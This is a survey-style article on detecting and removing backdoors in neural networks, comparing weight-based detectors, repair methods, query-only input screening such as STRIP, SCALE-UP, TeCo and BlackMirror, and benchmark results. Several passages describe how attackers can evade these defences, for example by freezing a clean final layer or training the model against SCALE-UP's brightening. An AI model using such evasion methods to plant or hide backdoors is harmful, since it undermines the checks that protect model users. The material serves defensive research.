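An earlier detector looked for an unusually high average weight in the target class, but backdoors don't always produce one. In a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor, Yu and colleagues found that training had raised the target class's bias instead. In other models, the average weight looked normal but the spread of the weights did not. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several statistics for each class and compares the resulting scores with those expected from a clean model. In a test with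 more than 5,000 backdoored models and 12 architectures, it detected 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, so a model-sharing site could scan every upload. However, at the test's false-alarm rate, 10,000 clean uploads would produce 95 false alarms.

This assumes that the backdoor changes the final layer. An attacker who controls training could freeze a clean final layer and train only the earlier layers to give triggered images the features of the target class. The final layer would then contain no trace of the backdoor.

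A defender can respond by examining every layer, but it is hard to know in advance what to look for. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a set of image classifiers for larger weights throughout the model, which might be expected because a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately reached an accuracy of 0.64, so the weights did contain some information about the poisoning.

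Huster and colleagues therefore use a learning algorithm to find the signs of a backdoor. They collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, pick the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups, and train a linear classifier on those weights to predict whether a model has a backdoor. If all the models started from the same public model, they first subtract its weights, which leaves only what the later training changed.

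Models that start from random weights are harder to compare. Swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the positions of the weights but not what the network does, so the same weight position can mean different things in two models. On such models the basic detector sometimes did little better than guessing. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the effect of position and improved the results considerably. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US government programme that supplied many of the test models, points out that sorting also discards the information the positions contained.

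The main drawback of this approach is that it requires collecting labelled models. Huster and colleagues used between 120 and 288 training models in each of the TrojAI tests they chose. For detectors that examine small add-ons to language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a method that needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for every base model. Huster and colleagues also warn that weight analysis may fail to find the poisoning in a model with plenty of spare capacity. Even when the verdict is correct, it doesn't give the owner the trigger, which could be used to repair the model.

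### Removing the backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor can reject the model, but may have no other model and no data to train one. To keep using the model safely, the owner must then repair it, and can use several methods to decide which weights to change.

In fine-pruning (2018), the defender runs clean images through the model, records how active each neuron is in one of the last layers, and removes the least active neurons first. They stop when accuracy on clean images starts to fall, then briefly train the remaining network on clean data. The method assumes the backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images. If the attacker makes the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same neurons, pruning can't separate them. The final round of training is meant to counter this, since it also changes the shared neurons. When Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their traffic-sign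 model, the model's performance dropped rapidly.

Using the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to remove worked better. Removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the ASR on traffic signs to nearly zero and lowered CA by about five percentage points. But in the face-recognition model where Neural Cleanse had found a different trigger from the attacker's, the same treatment cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, while the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would see only the first number and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

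Training the model to ignore the recovered trigger worked better. Wang and colleagues added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass through the data. In the traffic-sign model, the ASR fell from 97.40% to 0.14% and CA fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Training on clean images alone left the ASR at 95.69%. Jindal and colleagues ran a similar repair on their CLIP models with more controls:

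| Extra training on | Average ASR afterwards (84.4% before) |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 64.6% |
| Images with a random pattern | 52.7% |
| Images with the pattern found for a wrong class | 47.0% |
| Images with the pattern found for the flagged class | 6.1% |

Average CA stayed within about one percentage point of its original level in all four cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the right shortcut, which required gradients.

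Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from 2021, repairs a model without looking for a trigger. The defender makes a copy of the suspect model and trains it on a small clean dataset. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model becomes the student. At several layers, the defender combines the activations into an attention map, which shows the parts of the image where the network responds most strongly:

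$$A(F) = \sum_{c} |F_c|^{2}$$

$F_c$ is the grid of activations from one of the layer's filters. The student then trains on the clean data to classify the images correctly and to make its attention maps match the teacher's, so NAD corrects the intermediate layers as well as the final answer.

NAD relies on the first round of training to weaken the backdoor in the teacher. The clean-training result for the traffic-sign model shows that this can fail, and a student that copies a backdoored teacher may keep the backdoor. The defender can train the teacher for longer or on more varied images, but too much training on a small dataset can reduce CA.

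I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, turns the search for a trigger and the repair into a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part searches for the single pattern $\delta$, up to a maximum size $C$, that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer part changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model classifies those images correctly even with the pattern added. The two steps repeat. Changing the weights also changes which pattern is worst, and I-BAU includes this effect in its gradient, which is why its name contains "implicit". Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU does not need to test each class or identify the attacker's target class.

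The search relies on the assumption that the trigger acts like a limited pattern that works on many images. It may miss a trigger that is larger than $C$ or changes with each input. Defenders can raise $C$, but training a model to resist larger changes may reduce its accuracy on clean images. A repair does not always need the exact trigger, though. In the CLIP experiments, training against an added pattern reduced the ASR of WaNet from 92.99% to 5.27%.

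### Screening inputs with access to the weights

If the owner can't repair the model, access to its weights can still help catch triggered inputs. IBD-PSC, for example, amplifies weights in the batch-normalisation layers. These layers bring the signals in a network to a standard scale, multiply them by a learned number $\gamma$ and add another, $\beta$.

The defender multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last of these layers, then in the last two, adding one layer at a time until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images. Starting from that number of layers, the defender makes five altered models, each with one more amplified layer than the one before. For each input, the original model predicts a label and the five altered models each give a probability for that label. If the average is above 0.9, IBD-PSC rejects the input. It would reject an image with probabilities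 of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, which average 0.97, and accept one with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.36.

Hou and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. Amplification makes an image's features larger, and a backdoored model assigns any image with sufficiently large features to the target class. A triggered image is already assigned to that class, so its label does not change. The proof assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve and that the target class has the widest one.

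In the original 2024 tests, the method worked on three convolutional architectures:

| Architecture | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Seven attacks, three datasets | 0.940–1.000 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Four attacks, two datasets | 0.964–0.989 |
| MobileNet | Four attacks, two datasets | 0.937–0.986 |

IBD-PSC's advantage over the query-only SCALE-UP was largest for triggers that spread over the whole image. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC scored 0.998 against Blended and 0.984 against WaNet, while SCALE-UP scored 0.644 and 0.672. The two were close against BadNets patches, at 1.000 and 0.962. Hou and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that pixel values have a maximum, so a white pixel can't be made brighter, while weights have no such limit.

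All three architectures have batch-normalisation layers. Standard vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so IBD-PSC can't run on them without changes. Its performance also depends on which layers it amplifies. When Hou and colleagues amplified every layer instead of selecting some, the AUROC against Blended on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.664.

Clean images that belong to the target class are another weak point, because amplification may leave their labels unchanged too. In the WaNet model, IBD-PSC wrongly rejected 69.2% of these images and SCALE-UP wrongly rejected 76.7%, so access to the weights reduced the problem only a little. In the BadNets model, IBD-PSC wrongly rejected 0.2%.

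Hou and colleagues also trained models to evade IBD-PSC by keeping clean images correctly classified after amplification. The AUROC stayed above 0.97 for BadNets and for a trigger that rotates the image, but fell as low as 0.819 for WaNet. They say the method resists these attacks because it chooses layers automatically, so the layers that the defender amplifies usually differ from those that the attacker prepared for.

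## The case for defences that only query the model

A query-only defence is the only kind that customers of a closed online service can run. Its supporters also argue that it needs no rewriting when the developer changes the architecture, and that it tests the whole system that people use.

### A test that works on any model

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access to an AI system outside auditors need. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Only access to the trained model shows how the system will behave, because the same data or architecture can produce models that behave very differently. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. They liken this to crash-testing a car, while having the weights as well would be like also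 being able to inspect every part of the car.

The same black-box audit can cover many systems, as long as their inputs and outputs have the same form. For example, a method that alters an image and reads the label can run on any image classifier. Many white-box backdoor detectors are less portable. IBD-PSC depends on batch-normalisation layers, and detectors that classify weights need new reference models for each architecture.

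Queries also test all the parts of a system together. Cen and Alur give the example of a hiring tool that sorts applicants into job categories, scores each category with a different algorithm and turns the scores into recommendations. An auditor who inspected only one algorithm's weights could miss a fault elsewhere in the tool.

These arguments support black-box access as a minimum, but they don't show it is better than white-box access. Anyone with the weights can also send queries, and Cen and Alur say that queries are not always enough. Backdoors are hard to find with queries because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, and there are theoretical limits on how well an auditor can find it with queries alone.

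Input-level detection largely avoids this problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that a backdoor does nothing until the attacker sends an input with the trigger. A defender who screens every input therefore has the triggered input when the attack happens, and only has to notice that the model responds to it oddly.

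### STRIP: blending the input with clean images

STRIP blends each incoming image with randomly drawn clean images and averages the entropy of the model's predictions for the blends. It flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They trained a model to classify any digit with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After they added the square to the 8, the model predicted 7 for all four blends.

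Entropy measures this difference. If the model gives a blend a probability of 0.98 for 7 and 0.02 for one other digit, the entropy is about 0.14 bits. If it gives four digits a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. A triggered image should produce many blends like the first, and a clean image should produce more blends like the second.

In the original tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean images. At that threshold, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. It also detected large triggers, such as a Hello Kitty picture, which are difficult for defences that search for a small patch.

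STRIP assumes that the trigger works on almost any image and survives blending. A trigger that works only on certain classes may stop working in the blends. When Guo and colleagues tested such backdoors for the SCALE-UP paper, STRIP's AUROC was 0.617 on CIFAR-10 and 0.601 on TinyImageNet.

Gao and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a trigger that works on any image is one of the main strengths of a backdoor. Such a trigger lets an attacker put a sticker on a real object without controlling the rest of the scene, so an attacker who gives this up to evade STRIP has a less useful backdoor. This is a good reply for physical triggers such as stickers and sunglasses, but a weaker one for attackers who can edit the image file. They can use a trigger such as WaNet's warp, which works on nearly every image but may not survive blending.

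### SCALE-UP: brightening the input

SCALE-UP multiplies the image's pixel values instead of mixing in other pictures, and its score is the share of multipliers for which the label survives. If $C(x)$ is the label the model gives to image $x$ and $S$ is the set of multipliers, the scaled prediction consistency is

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and any product above 1 becomes 1. With multipliers of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while a pixel of 0.4 is already at the maximum in the first step. Two images might give these results:

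| Original label | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer (clean image) | Deer | Deer | Bird | Plane | Plane | 0.4 |
| Truck (triggered image) | Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the defender would flag only the second image. With five multipliers, the score can take only six values, so small changes to the threshold often don't affect which images are flagged.

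Clean images from some classes more often keep their predicted label when brightened, which causes false alarms. The version of SCALE-UP that uses clean data corrects for this by measuring how consistently clean images of the predicted class keep that label. The correction made little difference in the original tests. With 100 clean images per class, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.928 to 0.933.

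The SCALE-UP paper also offers a theoretical explanation. Its theorem states that, under a simplified model of a neural network, a triggered image keeps the target label when brightened, provided the training set contains nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones. Guo and colleagues poisoned only 5–10% of the training data in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases they tested.

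They compared STRIP with the version of SCALE-UP that needs no clean data. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, TinyImageNet | SCALE-UP, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
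| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.501 | 0.943 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 |

PhysicalBA uses a patch whose position and appearance can vary, as they would between photographs. TUAP is a clean-label attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

STRIP was nearly perfect against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but no better than chance against WaNet and ISSBA. Guo and colleagues attribute this to STRIP's assumption that every poisoned image carries the same trigger. That fits ISSBA, but WaNet applies the same warp to every image. STRIP more likely fails against WaNet because the trigger consists of small shifts in the image's own content, which are easily hidden when STRIP overlays another picture.

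SCALE-UP did better on these triggers, but its performance depended on the model's architecture. When Guo and colleagues replaced the ResNet with VGG-19, an older convolutional network, the code needed no changes, but the average AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 0.905 to 0.868. For ISSBA it fell from 0.948 to 0.767.

The results for WaNet also vary between papers. SCALE-UP scored 0.918 on CIFAR-10 in its own paper but 0.672 in the IBD-PSC paper. Part of the gap may be due to how the two groups trained their backdoored models. Guo and colleagues, who developed SCALE-UP, trained most of theirs without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped or cropped copies of training images.

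SCALE-UP assumes that the model has learned the trigger so strongly that brightening doesn't weaken it. An attacker can break this assumption by adding brightened, correctly labelled triggered images to the training objective, so that the model responds to the trigger only at its original brightness. This lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467 for a BadNets trigger. Guo and colleagues reply that the altered backdoor is fragile, because adding a little random noise to images greatly reduced that backdoor's success rate but barely affected the ordinary backdoor. A defender could therefore add noise to every input, although an attacker who expected this could train with noise too.

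Poorly learned backdoors are another difficulty. When Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP still scored above 0.95 when they counted only the triggers that worked, and above 0.8 when they counted all of them. The higher score matters more to a user, because a failed trigger does no harm. SCALE-UP can also fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where clean images may also keep their labels when brightened.

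### TeCo: comparing many kinds of damage

The choice of disturbance matters. When Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with random noise, SCALE-UP's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.724, and its AUROC against WaNet fell to chance. Liu and colleagues' method, TeCo, avoids relying on one disturbance by damaging the image in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, and comparing the results.

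Each of the 15 kinds of damage has five levels of severity. For each kind, the defender raises the level until the label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the recorded levels, and a high score suggests a trigger.

Suppose there are only five kinds of damage. A clean image might change label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49, because each kind of damage makes the object harder to recognise at about the same level. A triggered image might change label at levels 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, which have a standard deviation of 2.23, because two kinds of damage destroy the trigger at low levels while the other three leave it intact.

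According to Liu and colleagues, the pattern is uneven because a backdoored model learns one rule for ordinary images and another for triggered ones, and different kinds of damage affect the two rules differently. They tested TeCo with seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures, including some with transformer layers. Its AUROC was about 10% higher than those of earlier black-box methods, and its results varied much less between types of trigger. SCALE-UP appeared in the same year, and neither paper includes a test of the other's method.

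TeCo needs only labels and no clean images to calculate its score. It assumes that a trigger resists some kinds of damage better than others. A trigger that survived all 15 kinds at every level would give fifteen 6s and a standard deviation of zero, so TeCo would rate the image as perfectly normal. STRIP, which looks for predictions that never change, might catch such a trigger. Liu and colleagues built attacks designed to evade TeCo and concluded that existing triggers can't easily avoid the uneven pattern, but a new trigger made for the purpose might.

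### Judging a whole model from its labels

AEVA judges a whole model, as Neural Cleanse does, but has to estimate the gradients from labels.

To test class $t$, the defender takes a clean image from another class and blends it with an image of class $t$ until the result lies on the boundary between "$t$" and "not $t$". Near this boundary, tiny changes can switch the label. The defender sends $N$ copies with small random changes $u_i$ and calculates

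$$\tilde{g}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,u_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model answers $t$ and −1 if it doesn't. If copies with a brighter top-left pixel tend to get the label $t$, the average is positive at that pixel. The defender has then learned which direction to move the pixel without seeing a gradient or a probability.

The defender uses these estimates to find a small change that makes the model assign each image to class $t$. In a clean model, the change tends to spread over the image. In a backdoored model, it often concentrates on the trigger's pixels, because they have an unusually large effect on the target class. AEVA therefore records the largest value in each change.

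A single image can miss a backdoor, because some images give low peaks even when the model is backdoored. In the AEVA paper, Guo and colleagues found that 47% of the peaks for the attacker's target class fell within the range for clean classes. If the peaks are independent, the chance that six images all fall in that range is $0.47^6$, or about 1%. For each possible target class, AEVA takes the highest peak among the images from each source class and adds these peaks up. It then looks for a target class with an unusually high total, using the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse.

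Guo and colleagues compared AEVA with Neural Cleanse and DL-TND, another white-box detector, using four attacks on three datasets. AEVA was more accurate than Neural Cleanse in six of the twelve comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in one. DL-TND was more accurate than AEVA in all twelve. In the CIFAR-10 test with BadNets triggers, for example, AEVA classified 91.5% of models correctly, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse and 99.2% for DL-TND. A good query-only method can therefore match an older white-box one, but in these tests the best results still came from methods with access to the weights.

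AEVA relies on the trigger being compact. Large triggers spread the change over more pixels, and AEVA became unreliable on TinyImageNet once the trigger reached about 14 × 14 pixels in a 64 × 64 image. Several triggers for the same class cause a similar problem. With three triggers, AEVA classified only 48.3% of models correctly. Summing the five highest points of each change, instead of using only the highest, raised this to 88.3%.

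Guo and colleagues reply that people can see large triggers, or that the triggers make the model unstable if they are too faint to see. In one experiment, a faint trigger covering the whole image made the model so sensitive that slight random noise changed the label of 67.8% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. Defenders can also test for this instability. The point about visibility is weaker because often nobody looks at the images, and Gao and colleagues say in the STRIP paper that visibility often doesn't matter in automated systems.

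In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) take a simpler approach than AEVA and guess the trigger. They found that a guess doesn't have to be exact, so they don't need to try every patch an attacker could choose. When they varied the triggers of backdoored models, shape made little difference and the trigger worked over a range of positions, but size and colour mattered much more. They therefore try squares of several sizes and random colours at a few positions. Trying one random colour detected a backdoored model 54.14% of the time. Trying four would detect it about 96% of the time if the tries were independent.

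Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 288 models from the US government's TrojAI programme, drawn from a collection with 23 architectures. Its AUROC was 0.903, close to the 0.910 of ABS, a white-box method that stimulates individual neurons. This is good evidence that one query-only method can work across many architectures. However, they knew that the triggers were either polygons or one of five photo filters, and they had the list of filters. Their method also uses the model's output scores, which many services don't return.

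### TRIM: removing the trigger from the image

TRIM is designed to detect the trigger and recover the correct prediction. It searches for the part of the image that controls the prediction and paints over it.

A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. TRIM ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background. It paints over each remaining region separately, with content that fits the surroundings, and sends the result to the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then returns to the original image, paints over all the suspicious regions at once and uses the classifier's label for that version.

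Suppose a photograph of a dog has a small coloured square in one corner and the model labels it "truck". Painting over the grass doesn't change the label, but painting over the square changes it to "dog". TRIM marks only the square and returns "dog". The size limit matters because painting over the dog could also change the label.

*Beyond Small Patches* gives a best ASR of 1.16% and a best CA of 87.87% in its main comparison, but these come from different attacks. The ASR comes from a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, where CA was 82.53%, and the CA comes from a blended trigger, where ASR was 6.13%. The averages are a better guide:

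| Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with TRIM | CA without defence | CA with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |
| ImageNet-10 | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% | 76.81% |

ImageNet-10 has ten classes of larger photographs. One of the five attacks tested on it succeeded only 10.46% of the time without a defence, which lowers the average in the first column. For the other four attacks, TRIM reduced the average ASR from about 95% to 5%.

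TRIM reduced clean accuracy by about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet-10. A user who seldom faces attacks may find that loss too large, since TRIM could wrongly repair any clean image. ShrinkPad, an older method that slightly shrinks and pads the image, had lower accuracy than TRIM on CIFAR-10, at 73.34%, and left an attack success rate of 8.82%.

The method relies on the trigger occupying a region that TRIM can separate from the rest of the image. The main comparison used 3 × 3 pixel triggers, which suit this assumption, and the tests did not include WaNet, which warps the whole image. Triggers that change with each input were the hardest tested to defend against, with an ASR of 16.34% after purification.

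Two triggers in one image can also defeat the search. If either alone is enough to control the label, painting over one leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM may mark neither. According to the paper, TRIM stores the features of every trigger it finds, so if it has already found one of the two in another image, it can recognise that one and search for the other. In a test with two separate triggers, ASR fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, but the paper acknowledges that TRIM may miss triggers that interact in an image unlike any it has processed.

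### BlackMirror: from labels to generated pictures

Query-only detection also works on models that don't return labels, such as text-to-image models. A backdoor can make these models generate something the user didn't ask for. A trigger word in the prompt might replace a dog with a cat, add a logo, change the artistic style or produce the same picture every time.

An earlier black-box method, UFID, is similar to STRIP: it varies the prompt and checks whether the pictures remain unusually similar. It works when the backdoor always produces the same picture. It works less well when the backdoor changes only one object, because the rest of the picture still varies with the prompt.

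*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with the picture object by object. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. If the prompt is "a dog with an umbrella" and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree, then the dog is missing, and the cat and the tree are unexpected.

Ordinary models also add objects that the prompt doesn't mention, such as trees, so BlackMirror checks whether the differences persist. It removes some correctly drawn objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt and generates new pictures. The vision-language model then gives the probability that each picture contains a cat, and BlackMirror averages these probabilities. A backdoor should produce a cat nearly every time, while the tree will probably disappear. Without this check, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93.06% of clean prompts.

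The full BlackMirror method had an average F1 score of 89.46, against 72.29 for UFID. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered prompts that the detector catches, and a perfect score is 100. UFID did better against the backdoor that always produces the same image, scoring 90.91 against BlackMirror's 80.00. BlackMirror was competitive with NaviT2I, a white-box method that monitors the model's neurons and had an average F1 of 87.14.

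False alarms are BlackMirror's main weakness. It wrongly flagged 15.09% of clean prompts on average, compared with 9.27% for NaviT2I. Li and colleagues report a rate below 5% for attacks that replace an object, but the rates in their table are 14.29% and 10.34% for two of the four such attacks. Half the prompts in their tests contained a trigger, which makes the problem look smaller than it would be in practice. If only ten of 10,000 prompts contained a trigger, BlackMirror would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 1,500 false alarms.

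BlackMirror assumes that the trigger stays in the prompt when it removes correctly drawn objects. An attacker could choose "umbrella" as the trigger and have the model draw the umbrella correctly while turning a dog in the same prompt into a cat. Removing the umbrella would then switch off the backdoor, and the cat that revealed the attack would disappear. Because the removals are random, some versions of the prompt might keep the trigger, but the average probability must exceed 0.999 to meet the detector's threshold.

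### What the queries cost

The delay from extra queries can be small when a service runs the defence itself. SCALE-UP can send its altered images to the model as one batch, and in the original tests predictions were only about 5% slower than with no defence. A customer who pays per query would still pay for every altered image.

TeCo needs between 15 and 75 queries on top of the original, depending on how soon the labels change. A service that screens a million images a day would run between 16 and 76 million queries a day. Stopping each kind of damage as soon as the label changes saves queries, but the defender has to wait for each answer before sending the next altered image. Sending all the altered images together is faster but always uses all 75 queries.

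AEVA runs only once per model, but that run requires many queries. On CIFAR-10, it tests each of the ten classes as a possible target, using 40 images from each of the other nine. At 200 queries per gradient estimate, this takes 720,000 queries even if every image needs only one estimate. The same calculation gives 79 million for CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA could still detect most backdoors on TinyImageNet with clean images from only eight of the 200 classes, which would reduce both the queries and the data required. Zhang and colleagues' search averaged about 22 minutes per model in their test on 288 models.

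Much of the computation in TRIM and BlackMirror comes from the additional models. For TRIM, repainting 50 regions of a photograph with Stable Diffusion would take nearly five minutes. The TRIM paper reports a total of about seven seconds per photograph in another test, which would require much faster repainting or heavy use of stored results. BlackMirror generates about five extra pictures for each prompt it checks and also runs a language model and a vision-language model.

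The extra queries matter less to a customer who makes a few important decisions a day. A hospital that sends 50 scans to an outside service could screen them all with TeCo using at most 3,800 queries, including those for the original scans. A busy photo-sharing site would need far more queries, and checking only a sample of its images would let through most of the triggered ones.

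## The largest direct comparison across datasets and architectures

SCALE-UP's scores against WaNet differed widely between two papers from research groups that had each trained their own backdoored models. A benchmark reduces this problem by running many attacks and defences with the same code, data and training settings. BackdoorBench has more test runs than the benchmark by Abad and colleagues, but theirs covers a wider range of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet-1K.

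### BackdoorBench and BackdoorMBTI

Wu and colleagues published the first BackdoorBench results in 2022. They tested 8,000 combinations, running eight attacks against nine defences and with no defence, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five convolutional architectures. They trained every model from scratch with the same basic settings, which did not suit every architecture. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18 but 64.69% for EfficientNet-B3, and some attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3.

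The results depended on the architecture. For example, fine-tuning on clean images worked very well on MobileNetV3-Large, while most defences failed to remove the backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19.

Wu and colleagues also found that a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) sets aside the training examples that the model learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned, and then trains the model to forget them. In a CIFAR-10 test with a clean-label attack, none of the 500 examples that ABL set aside carried the trigger at a poisoning rate of 5%, but all 500 did at 10%.

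The 2024 version of BackdoorBench covers 11,492 combinations, with 12 attacks, 16 defences and four architectures, including a vision transformer. Wu and colleagues found that ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, did well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet.

BackdoorBench gives little evidence about query-only defences. None of the nine defences in the 2022 tests works through queries alone. The 2024 code includes STRIP and TeCo, but Wu and colleagues analyse results only for methods that filter the training data, change the training or repair the model. The main tests in both versions also used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels.

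*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same testing procedure to images, text and audio. It covers seven defences, including STRIP, and repeats the tests with noisy data and with a quarter of the labels wrong. However, it uses only one dataset and one architecture for each type of data: CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, short film reviews with the language model BERT, and spoken commands with a small convolutional network. If a defence works on images and fails on text, the cause could therefore be either the data or the architecture. For instance, fine-pruning left BERT with an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, because their version of fine-pruning prunes batch-normalisation layers and BERT has none.

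### What Abad and colleagues tested

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The 2,798 experiments that finished, not counting those with two of the detectors, took more than 170 days of computing time.

They used the four standard attacks and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single faint pattern computed to mislead the model on many images. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They chose 1% and 5% because these are the most common in published work, and added the other two as extremes. They also ran the defences on unpoisoned models to measure how much harm a defence does when there is no backdoor to remove.

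Some of the attacks hardly worked on some datasets. The table gives the ASR without a defence, averaged over the four architectures:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
| WaNet | 77.5% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| AdvDoor | 4.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 68.7% | 0.9% |

Only BadNets, Blended and WaNet can therefore be used to assess a defence on all three datasets. Narcissus had a particular disadvantage on ImageNet-1K because it can poison only the target class, which makes up about 0.1% of the dataset.

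The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its summary and 15 elsewhere. Its list has 15 rows, but one row contains both I-BAU and BAN, so there are 16 methods:

| When the defence acts | Defences |
|---|---|
| Before training | Incompatibility Clustering, Metasift |
| During training | Spectral Signatures, Trap-and-Replace, Reback, PDB, ABL, CBD |
| After training, using the model's internals | NAD, I-BAU, AIBD, BadExpert, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn, BAN |
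| After training, using only queries | SCALE-UP |

Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its official code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, since most papers do not explain how to choose settings for an unfamiliar model. They concede that several defences probably performed worse as a result.

### From small datasets to ImageNet

NAD and PDB gave the best results on the two smaller datasets. NAD repairs a model after training, while in PDB the developer plants a second, harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. On MNIST, both reduced the ASR to about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99%. On CIFAR-100, their ASRs were higher, but they still balanced ASR and accuracy better than most other methods.

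Neither was usable on ImageNet-1K. The table compares seven defences at a poisoning rate of 5%, with results averaged over architectures and attacks. Without a defence, the backdoored models averaged about 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-100 | CA, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet-1K | CA, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
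| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | No result | No result |
| Trap-and-Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 78.0% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 19.0% |

These averages leave out runs that failed, so two rows may cover different sets of models. BadExpert, which screens inputs using a second model made from the suspect one, has a higher average accuracy than the undefended models, probably because its average includes a larger share of results from the vision transformer, the most accurate of the four networks.

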